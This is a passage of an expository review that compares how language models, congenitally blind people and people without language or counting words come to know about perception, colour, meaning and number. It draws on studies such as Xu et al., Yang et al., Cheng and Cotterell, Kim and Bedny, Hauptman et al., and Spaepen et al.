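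In a third analysis, Xu and colleagues compared words on several qualities together. Pasta and roses both have strong smells, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance are included. The researchers calculated how similar each pair of words was across the senses, across the actions and across the non-sensorimotor qualities, then checked whether the same pairs were similar in the models' ratings and in people's. For OpenAI's models, agreement was only slightly lower on the senses than on the non-sensorimotor qualities, but much lower on actions. Google's models did much worse on both senses and actions, with no significant difference between the two. The evidence that models are weakest on actions therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's models. PaLM 2 also returned no ratings for many words, including almost half of those in the sensory tests.

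The pattern hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were, so it is probably not just a result of abstract words being easier for models to rate. The researchers suggest that people may seldom describe movements in writing, or that knowledge of movements may depend more on performing them. The first explanation seems plausible, because a recipe may include squeezing a lemon but doesn't usually describe how the hand should move, but these ratings cannot show which is right.

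The ratings measure knowledge about experience, not the experience itself or the ability to recognise things. A model could correctly rate lemons as strongly connected with taste even if it had no information about how they taste. All four models date from 2023, so their scores do not show how well current systems would perform or the most that anyone could learn from text.

### Whether images help

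If models do badly on sensory qualities because they have only read about the world, training on images should help with those related to vision. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM 2. They first used the human ratings to measure how closely each quality was related to vision. For example, the ease of imagining something was closely related to vision, while taste was almost unrelated.

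GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the qualities most closely related to vision, and the strength of that relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2, the figure was 26%. These results fit the idea that images help, but the models also differed in other ways, and the companies had not published enough detail for the researchers to isolate the effect of images. Xu and colleagues also report that a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4, which they see as support for their main conclusion. However, DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so its performance suggests that something other than images could have produced much of GPT-4's improvement.

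Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between text-only models and the vision models that developers had built from them by adding image training. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. One was whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and another was whether a person's elbows are above or below their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. The questions contained no pictures, so both kinds of model could answer them.

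| Text-only model | Score | Vision model built on it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | LLaVA1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | LLaVA1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 51.00% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.32% | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 63.89% |

The vision models scored 2.32 percentage points higher on average, which Yang and colleagues describe as no clear advantage. But all four improved, so the images may have helped a little. In the test with synonyms and opposites, the vision models did about as well as the text-only models they were built on, or worse.

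Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score of the models on the question test, 69.04%, compared with 86% for a group of seven graduate students. The students' lead came entirely from the questions about sight. On the questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, Claude scored 91.63% and the students 88%. Even Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a text-only model, scored 86.25% on these. At least for questions like these, text seems to contain most of what people know about how loud, rough, bitter or fragrant things are.

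The low scores on sight may have more to do with spatial reasoning than with vision. Models did worst on questions that required them to rotate a symbol, fold a shape or imagine the position of a body, while the questions about the other senses mostly asked them to compare familiar things. Yang and colleagues suggest that the images don't help much because vision models usually learn from captioned still pictures, which show little of how things move or change. Training GPT-4o Mini on questions from the test raised its score from 58.21% to 79.29%, but it remained weak on the spatial ones. The models in this study are now old, and most of those in the matched pairs were small.

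These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Xu and colleagues asked models to estimate how much people use each sense, while most of Yang and colleagues' questions were about the properties of particular things. A model could correctly answer that frying is louder than steaming and still estimate poorly how strongly people associate "fry" with hearing. The matched pairs are better evidence on the narrower question of whether images help, though they only show the effect of adding images to a model that has already learned from text.

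### Getting more out of a text-only model

How a researcher questions a text-only model may also affect how much it seems to know. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) studied Qwen3, a family of text-only models, in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*. They gave the models captions from 1,024 Wikipedia images and gave the images to a separate model trained only on pictures. For each caption, they found the captions that the text model treated as most similar, then checked how many of these belonged to images that the picture model also treated as similar. They did the same with recorded sounds and a model trained only on audio.

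Telling the text model to imagine seeing what the caption described brought its groupings closer to the picture model's and further from the audio model's. Telling it to imagine hearing the scene had the opposite effect. For example, without either instruction, the model responded to the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a rice dish, by writing about where the dish came from. The most similar captions then included ones about a lizard species in Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to imagine seeing it, the model described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the most similar captions were about other food.

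The instruction worked only when the model wrote a continuation. When the researchers measured its internal numbers right after it read the caption, the instruction made the match worse. The words in the continuation also had to suit the scene. Removing the sensory words reduced the match, and so did adding random visual words to the captions. Larger models generally matched the picture and audio models more closely.

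The instruction may simply lead the model to write out visual details it learned from people's descriptions, which then affect its later processing. The model need not perceive anything for this to happen, despite the paper's title. But the results do suggest that tests can underestimate what a model has learned from text. Xu and colleagues asked only for a rating of each word, so the models had no chance to describe it first. However, the practical benefit in Wang and colleagues' test was small. When a text-only model answered questions about images using only captions, asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78% to 67.14%.

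### What an utterance leaves open

In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) prove a limit on how often a listener could work out what a speaker means from the words of an utterance alone. The limit applies to any system, no matter how much text it has learned from.

Their proof uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a speaker is equally likely to mean any of four things, the entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which. If there are two equally likely meanings, the entropy is 1 bit. Let M be the speaker's meaning, U the utterance, and C the context, which covers everything else that the speaker and listener share, including the scene around them and any earlier conversation. Then H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance, and H(M|U,C) is what remains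 when the listener also knows the context. The difference between them is the information that the context adds, written I(M;C|U). Therefore:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

Cheng and Cotterell assume that people usually understand each other, so little uncertainty about meaning remains given both the utterance and its context (H(M|U,C) is small). Context must therefore remove most of the uncertainty that the utterance leaves.

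This uncertainty limits how often a guess can be right. Suppose a system guesses the meaning from the utterance and is right with probability p_e. (The letter e often stands for error, but here p_e is the probability of success.) Someone who sees the guess and wants to know the true meaning could first ask whether the guess is right. The uncertainty about that answer is written H₂(p_e). If the guess is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p_e, then n − 1 of the n possible meanings remain, leaving at most log₂(n − 1) bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the guess is therefore at most H₂(p_e) + (1 − p_e) log₂(n − 1).

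Since the system based its guess only on the utterance, the guess can't contain more information about the meaning than the utterance did. So H(M|U) can't be larger than this total either. Rearranging gives the limit:

p_e ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p_e)] / log₂(n − 1)

For example, suppose a speaker is equally likely to mean a riverbank, a financial bank, a cricket bat or a flying bat. If she says "bank", two equally likely meanings remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Anyone standing beside her would know which one she meant, so the context would supply that missing bit. Solving the formula for p_e with H(M|U) = 1 and n = 4 gives a maximum accuracy of about 81% for a listener who hears only the word. But that listener can only guess between the two meanings, and so will be right at most half the time.

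The limit is so high because the formula accounts for the amount of uncertainty but not how it is distributed. One bit of uncertainty could also mean that one meaning has a probability of 81% and the other three share the rest equally. In that case a listener could be right 81% of the time. The limit is therefore a ceiling, and in many situations no system can reach it.

Cheng and Cotterell also prove a version for meanings that vary continuously, such as shades of colour, where a guess counts as correct if it is close enough. They checked both versions with artificial languages in which they controlled how much each signal revealed about the meaning. Small neural networks trained on these languages always stayed below the ceiling and did better as the signals became more informative.

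They also tested six existing models, three of them trained on images, on two tasks with human language. In the first, the models had to identify the pronoun in lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, and it was missing from 20.3% of the 904,996 lines the researchers selected from an existing collection. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was about 94%. A simple rule that copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time, and none of the models did considerably better. In the second task, the models had to work out which colour a person had described to a partner who could see the same three colours. A description such as "darkish red" can be enough to pick out one of three colours but not to identify an exact shade. The ceiling for getting reasonably close was 70%, and all the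 models scored below it.

The limit follows from a proof, so the models could hardly have exceeded it unless the researchers had estimated the uncertainty wrongly. The experiments are more useful for showing how much the missing context matters in practice, and that training a model on images does not help much if it can't see the scene in question. The models were fairly small, and Cheng and Cotterell expect that larger ones might come closer to the limit.

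The paper's title suggests a broader conclusion than its proof supports. The limit applies to working out what a speaker means on a particular occasion, not to learning what words mean in general. Someone can know both meanings of "bank" and still be unable to tell which one a stranger had in mind. A text-only model could likewise learn from many sentences that "bank" has two meanings, even if some of those sentences remain ambiguous. Earlier conversation also counts as context, so a model that reads a whole conversation has some of the information that the proof assumes is missing.

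People face the same uncertainty when they find a single sentence on a scrap of paper. The amount of uncertainty depends on the kind of text. Characters on television can leave out a pronoun because the audience can see who they are talking to. Authors of novels and textbooks can't rely on that, so they have to put more of the context into words.

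## What people born blind know about how things look

Text contains a good deal of information about how things look, but it is hard to tell how much of it people learn from words, because most readers have also seen the things they read about. This is easier to study in people born blind, who hear much the same language as the sighted speakers around them but cannot have learned how anything looks by seeing it.

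Colour is the clearest case, because nobody can feel or hear it. Size, shape and texture are harder to interpret, since blind people can learn about these by touch. But very few people have touched a hippo, so a blind person who knows roughly what shape one is probably learned it from language or from a toy.

### Visual words without vision

Locke thought a blind man could not understand "scarlet", and from the 1930s some educational psychologists similarly called blind people's visual words "verbalisms", because they thought the words were empty. *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, by Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, describes the research that did most to challenge this idea, published by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman in 1985. It included Kelli, a four-year-old girl who was blind from birth. When the researchers told Kelli to look, she held out her hands to examine something.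 When they asked her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. So she understood that she looked with her hands and that her mother looked with her eyes. She also knew that physical things have colours, which sighted people could perceive but she could not.

Landau and Gleitman found that blind children start using "look" and "see" at about the same age as sighted children. They suggested that grammar helps both groups learn how the two words differ in meaning. People say "look at" but not "see at", and they say "I see that it's late" but not "I look that it's late". A child who notices this has a clue that seeing is a way of finding something out.

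Several researchers have since asked blind adults how similar colours are. On average, their answers form the usual colour wheel, in which red is close to orange, orange is close to yellow, and violet falls between blue and red. But blind people's answers vary more than sighted people's do. Some reproduce the wheel and others are nothing like it, which suggests that language can convey how colours relate to each other but doesn't do so reliably.

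Results for verbs were more consistent. In 2019, Bedny and colleagues asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar verbs are in meaning, using 2,041 pairs such as "to peek" and "to stare". The researchers then correlated each group's average ratings with those of 266 other sighted people. For verbs of seeing, the correlation was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group. For verbs of giving off light, such as "sparkle", it was 0.93 for the blind group and 0.91 for the sighted group. Both groups distinguished long, intense looks from brief ones, and steady lights such as a glow from unsteady ones such as a twinkle.

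These ratings test what people can infer about looking and light, not whether they could recognise a twinkle. Blind people might also have based their ratings on which words they hear together, without knowing much about what the words mean. Bedny and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because blind people also define visual words well. One blind woman explained that noticing something means understanding it as well as seeing it, and that a person could sit in a rocking chair without noticing its colour.

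### Sorting animals by appearance

Verbs such as "peek" describe what people do, which a blind person can learn a lot about from conversation. What a particular animal looks like seems harder to learn without seeing it. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 congenitally blind adults with two sighted groups, 20 people tested in the laboratory and 35 tested online.

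In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles, separately for shape, skin texture and colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated what proportion of each group had put the two in the same pile, then correlated the blind group's proportions with those of the sighted group in the laboratory. The researchers also asked participants to describe their piles, and used the sighted people's descriptions to measure how easy each quality is to put into words. This measure is higher when people use fewer words and agree more on which ones to use.

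| | Shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of putting into words | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Blind group compared with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average sighted person compared with sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average blind person compared with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The groups agreed closely on shape and texture but much less on colour. Sighted people sorted animals into piles by colour, such as white (polar bear, sheep, swan), pink (pig, flamingo) and black-and-white. The blind group's results contained no such clusters.

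Individual blind people agreed less with the sighted group than the averages suggest. For shape, the gap between the blind and sighted averages was not statistically significant, but a study with 20 people in each group could easily miss a moderate difference. At least 30% of the blind participants gave answers about shape, texture, height and size that the researchers could not distinguish from those of sighted people, but none did so for colour.

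Participants also ranked 13 animals by size and 15 by height. The average rankings were nearly identical in the blind and sighted groups, but blind participants made fewer distinctions between particular animals. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted participants consistently ranked bears as larger than cows, or giraffes as taller than elephants.

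The blind participants came from a national convention of blind people in Florida and had an average of 15.5 years of education. People with less schooling, or fewer chances to talk about how things look, might know less.

### Remembering descriptions or working things out

Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, even though colour was easy to describe. Sighted people could describe their colour piles in a word or two, and 90% of them used the same basic labels. Their descriptions of shape were long and varied, and often fitted several piles equally well. These results count against the obvious explanation of blind people's knowledge, which is that they remember what sighted people tell them, such as that elephants are grey. If that were so, they should know most about the qualities that are easiest to describe.

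Kim and colleagues proposed that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that birds have feathers and wings can work out that ostriches have them too after learning that ostriches are birds. This works fairly well for shape and texture, because related animals tend to have similar bodies and skins. It works badly for colour, because animals that are not closely related, such as polar bears, swans and sheep, can all be white.

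To test this, the researchers compared people's piles with the evolutionary distances between the animals. For shape and texture, the piles were moderately correlated with evolutionary distance in both groups (between 0.45 and 0.56). For colour, the correlation was close to zero for sighted people but 0.21 for blind people. Blind participants therefore seem to have used an animal's kind to roughly infer its colour, even though kind is a poor guide to colour.

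The blind participants' mistakes are probably the best evidence that they infer how animals look. When the researchers asked whether hippos have scales, feathers, skin or fur, half of the blind participants chose fur, as did 45% for rhinos and 30% for elephants. Almost all sighted participants chose skin. Probably nobody had told the blind participants that hippos are furry, but most familiar land mammals are, so fur is a reasonable guess. For sharks, 55% of blind participants chose scales, while 75% of sighted participants chose skin. Sharks have tiny scales that are hard to see, so reasoning from the fact that sharks are fish worked better here than remembering what they look like.

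The researchers also asked which of three animals differed most in shape from the other two. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Among blind people, 63% chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Locke's point, that touch gives blind people the idea of shape but not of colour, might also explain the difference between the two. If so, "polar bears are white" gives a blind person only a link between words, which may be harder to remember or use. The researchers doubt this because blind people learn many facts about colour, but they say they cannot fully rule it out. But Locke's point would not explain why blind people said hippos have fur.

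### The dispute over word patterns

In a reply published the same year, *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that Kim and colleagues had dismissed language too quickly. They used distributional learning programs that learn by predicting words. The programs had no procedure for explicit reasoning, but the similarities they found between animals partly matched how both blind and sighted people had sorted them. The programs also correctly identified whether an animal has scales, skin, fur or feathers much more often than chance. Like blind people's answers, they contained less information about colour than about shape.

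Lewis and colleagues applied the same method to ratings of verbs such as "sparkle". The programs' similarity scores correlated at 0.63 with blind people's ratings and at 0.59 with sighted people's. The researchers also asked how blind people learn which animals are related, and showed that patterns of word use contain much of this information too.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, replied that they had never meant to reject language as a source, and that blind people may well learn from it which animals are related. They disagreed about how people then learn what the animals look like. Blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the program, which made mistakes that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. Lewis and colleagues reported a significant correlation between the program's results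 for texture and people's judgements, while Kim and colleagues said the program matched people on shape but not on texture.

The two groups disagree partly because they asked different questions. Lewis and colleagues showed that text contains the information, while Kim and colleagues wanted to know how a person gets from what she hears to a belief about hippos. The goldfish mistake shows that this program was a poor model of people, but a better program might not make it. The two explanations may also overlap. A program that associates hippos with fur because it treats them like other mammals is doing something similar to inference from kind, even if it never reasons explicitly.

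In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) raised the more damaging objection that blind people might do badly on colour simply because the descriptions they hear are unhelpful. People rarely mention what everyone can see, and Kim and colleagues had measured how easily people can describe colours when asked, but not how often they do so in ordinary speech. Ostarek and colleagues searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the 30 animals in the experiment. For 23 of them, the colour that speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one. For example, "white elephant" was more common than "gray elephant". Only 25% of the colour descriptions gave the animal's typical colour.

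Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* that blind participants still gave animals their typical colours more often than other colours. If the participants had only absorbed which words occur together, they should have said that elephants are white. Many of the misleading phrases came from names such as the Pink Panther and the Red Lion Hotel, which people know not to take as descriptions of animals. A listener who hears "this crow is white" may conclude that crows usually aren't, since otherwise the speaker would have no reason to mention it.

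This is a good reply to the idea that people just count words, but the original argument still fails. If sighted people seldom state the typical colours of animals, blind people's poor knowledge of them is not evidence against learning from descriptions. The evidence for inference has to come from the pattern of mistakes, which the subtitles do not explain.

Ostarek and colleagues also called the inference account circular, because people must first learn about kinds of animals, probably from language. Savic made the same objection in *Seeing Through Language*, a talk about the speech that a blind child hears. Inference therefore cannot be the only way people learn, but Kim and colleagues had not claimed that it was. Somebody has to tell a blind child that birds have feathers, or let her touch one. After that, she can infer that each new bird she hears about has feathers without being told.

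In *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment with 21 Italians who were blind by the age of three and 21 who were sighted. Participants heard real and invented adjectives and pressed a key to say which were real. Both groups responded faster to words with many close neighbours in meaning, as measured by a program trained on text, but the effect was stronger in the blind group. Anceresi and colleagues concluded that people without vision rely more on patterns of word use. However, the difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the task did not test what participants knew about how things look.

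### Why things have the colours they do

Blind people may not know an animal's colour but still understand a lot about how colour works. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues studied this understanding in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). According to the US National Eye Institute (2021), blind participants understood as well as sighted ones that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. The science writer Emma Barratt reports that they also made similar inferences about completely new objects when they knew only the objects' category.

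Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, give another example from the 2021 study. Both groups thought that two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars were. A stop sign needs its colour to work, but a car runs equally well in any colour. Someone who knows what stop signs are for can work this out without ever having seen one.

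Particular colours are less predictable. Hauptman and colleagues report that in one study only 50% of blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did. But most blind people know that school buses are yellow, which they could have learned only because somebody told them. So blind people remember some descriptions, and the disagreement is about how much of their knowledge comes from them.

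In an experiment published in 2025, Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 congenitally blind and 59 sighted adults to estimate how many colours various artefacts have. The 60 artefacts came in pairs with similar shapes, and in each pair, many colours would help only one of the objects do its job. For instance, a fairy tale book is colourful to attract children, but an instruction manual doesn't need to be. Fruit sweets come in different colours to show their flavours, which painkillers don't have. If blind people reason about what the makers intended, they should estimate more colours for the fairy tale books and fruit sweets.

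They did, and the effect was about the same size in both groups. The researchers had also asked 20 other sighted people how useful it would be for each object to have many colours. These ratings correlated at 0.82 with the blind group's estimates and at 0.84 with the sighted group's.

Hauptman and colleagues measured agreement by correlating each person's answers with the average answers of 40 of the sighted participants. The average correlation was 0.59 for blind people and 0.72 for the other 19 sighted people. The gap was larger for differences within each pair, such as how many more colours a fairy tale book has than a manual. The correlation for these differences was 0.86 between the two sighted groups and 0.51 between the blind and sighted groups. The researchers suggest that sighted people partly remember real books and sweets, whereas blind people rely more on reasoning about intentions.

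Participants' explanations support this. One sighted person said the fairy tale books at home were colourful. A blind person said such books are usually for children and that colours get a child's attention. People often explain their answers after the fact, so these comments alone would be weak evidence, but they fit the numbers blind people gave before anyone asked them for reasons.

### A system that claims to have seen manuals

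Hauptman and colleagues gave the same task to a version of GPT-4 that accepts only text. Its estimates correlated with those of both blind and sighted individuals at about 0.50 on average. It also gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Its differences within pairs correlated with the blind group's (0.60) but not significantly with the sighted group's (0.23). At least one of its answers was very strange, an estimate for scrapbooking tape of far more colours than people gave.

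Comparing 0.50 with the human figures is not quite fair. Averaging the answers of 40 people removes many individual quirks, so the average agrees with the reference group more easily than a single system does. It is also unclear how much GPT-4 learned from text alone. Hauptman and colleagues describe it as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues classed it as a model whose training included images. A model that cannot receive pictures from its users may still have learned from pictures during training.

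When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its estimate for the instruction manual, its answer began "Most I’ve seen usually have a base color", although it had never seen a manual in the ordinary sense. This is probably because language models learn from text written mostly by sighted people, who often justify a claim about how something looks by saying they have seen it. One sighted participant gave nearly the same reason, that manuals are not usually colourful "from my experience".

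We can therefore learn very little from the answer about how GPT-4 arrived at its number. The same is true when its explanations sound more like a blind person's. GPT-4 wrote that most fairy tale books have colourful pictures to make the stories more engaging. This explanation refers to a purpose, but GPT-4 could have picked it up in the same way as the sentence about manuals. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like a theory of why objects have the colours they do, or has only memorised far more text than a person could.

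Kelli also used a word for seeing without being able to see, but the word was connected to something she could do. When she heard "look", she reached out to examine something. GPT-4's "I've seen" had no such connection in this task.

### First words of blind and deaf children

If perception makes words easier to learn, the effect should be clearer in young children than in adults, who have had decades to learn about things they cannot perceive. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) used checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. They matched each of 36 blind children with two sighted children who said the same total number of words. The blind children were older, averaging 32 months compared with 24, because most blind children start talking later.

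The researchers then examined ten visual words, such as "blue" and "see", ten words about sound, such as "meow" and "loud", and ten abstract words, such as "time" and "pretend". The blind and sighted children did not differ significantly on the sound or abstract words, but the blind children said fewer of the visual words.

Campbell and colleagues describe sighted children as 7.08 times more likely to say a visual word, but this overstates the effect because 7.08 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If a blind child had a 50% chance of saying a word, multiplying her odds of 1 to 1 by 7.08 would give a sighted child a chance of about 88%, which is less than twice as high. The figure also seems to compare the gap between the groups on visual words with their gap on words about sound, rather than comparing blind and sighted children directly.

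The results for deaf children were less clear. The researchers compared 20 deaf children who had cochlear implants and were learning spoken English with 40 hearing children. The deaf children were less likely to say the selected words overall, but the gap was not significantly larger for words about sound than for visual words. It was larger for abstract words, perhaps because the children had started hearing language late and abstract words depend more on language. But when the researchers compared 36 deaf children who started learning American Sign Language late with 72 who learned it from birth, they did not find a larger gap for abstract words.

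In both of these signing groups, children were more likely to produce signs for visual things than signs about sound. We would expect this if perception helps, but the researchers had only six signs about sound and no hearing signers for comparison.

Parents' checklists also record what children say, not what they understand. A blind toddler might understand "blue" to some extent but have little reason to say it. Together with the results for adults, the study suggests that sight helps children start using visual words earlier, and that language and other experience later make up much of the difference.

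### Touch, hearing and other people

People born blind learn about things through their other senses as well as through language. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch adults to rate how strongly people experience 100 things through each of six senses, on a scale from 0 to 5. Most of the blind participants had been blind since birth or their first year, though one had lost her sight at five.

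The blind participants gave vision an average rating of 4.09 and the sighted participants gave it 4.36, not a significant difference. The question was about people in general, so these ratings show that blind people know how much others depend on sight. The blind group's average rating for touch was higher, at 3.35 compared with 2.74. They gave touch higher ratings for food, musical instruments, fabrics and things with strong smells, but not for animals. This may be because blind people handle objects such as fruit and flutes every day but rarely touch animals such as alligators and storks.

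If so, animals are a good choice for studying what language can teach, but a poor guide to what blind people know in general. Discussing their 2019 results, Kim and colleagues also note that people in industrialised societies know little about animals compared with people who live closer to nature, and that blind people may share more knowledge with sighted people about things that matter in their daily lives. Kelli, for example, knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

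Blind people's social lives also give them more than sentences to learn from. They can ask what colour a shirt is, find out from someone's reaction that they have misunderstood, and learn which colours people care about. They know what it is like to want a child's attention or to search for the right booklet, which may help them guess what an object's makers intended. A blind person's theory about why fairy tale books are colourful could come partly from this experience and only partly from words.

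These studies also cannot show how much blind people learned from text. Participants read Braille cards or listened to software that read the questions aloud, but they had learned about hippos and stop signs from an unknown mixture of books, lessons and conversation. To separate these sources, researchers would need to compare blind people who read a lot with those who learn mostly through conversation.

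## What people lack without language, and without writing

A few people grow up without a language, although they can see and touch the world and live among other people. Their position is the opposite of that of people born blind, who have the language of those around them but lack one of the senses. The ones researchers know most about are deaf, have hearing parents who do not sign, and live too far from a school or community where they could learn a sign language. They usually invent gestures to communicate with their families. Researchers call these gestures homesign and their users homesigners.

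Comparing homesigners with people who learned an existing spoken or signed language gives some idea of what inherited language provides. Researchers have studied what writing adds by comparing people who can read with people who speak the same language but can't read.

### How a counting list gives a child exact numbers

Researchers can test a person's grasp of number without using words, for example by putting seven stones on a table and gesturing for the person to put down the same number.

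Carrigan, Coppola and Shusterman (2022) describe two ways of judging quantity that need no symbols and that newborn babies and other animals share. Neither is enough for the idea of exactly seven. The first tracks up to three objects exactly. The second handles larger sets only approximately, so someone relying on it could tell 10 sheep from 20 but probably not from 11.

The psychologist Susan Carey has proposed that children get from these beginnings to exact numbers by using a list of words. A child first learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what the words mean. Then she learns that "one" means one thing. Asked for one spoon, she gives one, but asked for three, she grabs a handful. Over the following months she learns "two", then "three" and perhaps "four", and she can check each of these against sets she recognises at a glance. She can then notice that moving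 one word along the list goes with adding one object. If she assumes that the rest of the list works the same way, "seven" must mean one more than "six", even though she cannot see the difference between six spoons and seven. To find out how many spoons there are, she says one word for each spoon, and the last word is the answer.

Children in different societies go through the same stages of learning to count, but at different ages. According to MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers*, children in industrialised societies start learning to count at about two and understand counting well by four or five. Among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, children start at about five and reach that understanding at about eight.

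Some nativists reject Carey's account. They think children already have the concept of an exact number and only need to learn which word goes with which number, though this makes it hard to explain why children take so long to learn each of the first few words. Evidence also suggests that the last step comes later than Carey supposed. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner reported in 2012 that many children who could count out a requested number of objects did not know which number word applied after someone added one more. These children may have learned counting as a procedure and understood only later why it works. On all of these accounts, children get the list of number words from other people.

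### Adults without a counting list

If the list matters this much, adults who never learned one should have trouble with exact numbers above three or four. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon are the best-known test. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reports that their language has only three words for quantities, which mean roughly one, roughly two and many. In 2004, Peter Gordon asked a handful of Pirahã adults to match the number of objects he laid out, and concluded that they did not represent exact quantities above three. Michael Frank and colleagues repeated some of his tasks in 2008 with 14 Pirahã adults. The participants could match larger sets when the objects stayed in view in a row, because they could put one object opposite each, but they had trouble when they had to remember a large set.

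Speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language, have expressions for numbers up to five but seem to use them approximately. In a 2004 study, Pierre Pica and colleagues tested 55 speakers. The speakers could compare large sets approximately, but when asked for exact answers, they became less accurate as the sets got bigger.

These results have an obvious alternative explanation. People in both groups have little reason to care whether there are eight or nine of something, so they may lack practice and not just words. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tried to separate the two by studying four homesigners in Nicaragua, where people use exact numbers every day. (The "language model" in their title is a language to learn from, not an AI system.)

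The four homesigners were between 20 and 29 and did not know each other. They had paid jobs and hearing friends. All four recognised coins and notes and knew which were worth more. Three did better than chance on every money task, including one that involved comparing nine 10-unit coins with a 100-unit note. The researchers also tested four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school and two deaf Americans who were fluent in American Sign Language. The experimenter explained the tasks to the deaf Americans with the same gestures she used with the homesigners. If the Americans understood her, the homesigners' mistakes were probably not due to poor instructions.

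When the homesigners retold short cartoons to a friend or relative, they held up fingers to show how many things there were, but the number was often slightly wrong. One held up nine fingers for ten sheep. In the matching tasks, participants had to put out as many poker chips as the experimenter had, or knock on her fist as many times as she had knocked on theirs. In another task, they saw a card for a second or two and reported how many things were on it.

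| Correct answers | Homesigners (4) | Unschooled hearing adults (4) | Deaf signers (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching sets of one to three | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Matching larger sets | 33% | 91% | 94% |
| Larger sets on cards seen briefly | 31% | 34% | 50% |

The last row shows that the homesigners estimated about as well as the hearing adults when nobody had time to count. When everyone had unlimited time with the cards, the other groups counted and did much better, but the homesigners were right on only 44% of the larger sets.

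The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact number. In one task, the experimenter put some objects in a box, held up that many fingers, and then either removed one object, doubled the number, stirred the objects or left them alone. If the number had not changed, the homesigners repeated the original gesture 97% of the time. If it had changed, they never repeated it, and they usually adjusted their fingers in the right direction. They could therefore reason about exact number, even though they could not reliably recognise a set of seven.

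The homesigners sometimes raised one finger for each object they could see, which helped. When the chips stayed in view, they were right 61% of the time for larger sets, and their mistakes were small. But they didn't line up their chips with the experimenter's, and none of them used their fingers to keep track of knocks, when it would have helped most. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that the homesigners lacked a fixed symbol for each number, or the idea that every number has a next one. The researchers could not tell which part of language would have provided what was missing, and they say that a tally system, written numerals or an abacus might have provided it too.

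*Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) reports a study of 30 Tsimane' adults, which avoided comparing different cultures. The Tsimane' language has words for numbers up to 100, but many speakers know only some of them. Half the participants could count to somewhere between six and 20, and the other half to at least 40. The experimenters laid out objects in a horizontal line and asked participants to make a vertical line with the same number, so they couldn't just put one object opposite another. According to MIT News, people started making mistakes just below the highest number they could count to. Someone who could count to 10 went wrong at eight or nine, and someone who could count to 15 went wrong at 13 or 14.

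This is better evidence than a general difference between good and poor counters, which schooling or intelligence could explain. Those factors probably wouldn't produce mistakes so close to each person's own limit. However, nobody taught the participants new number words to see whether their limit moved.

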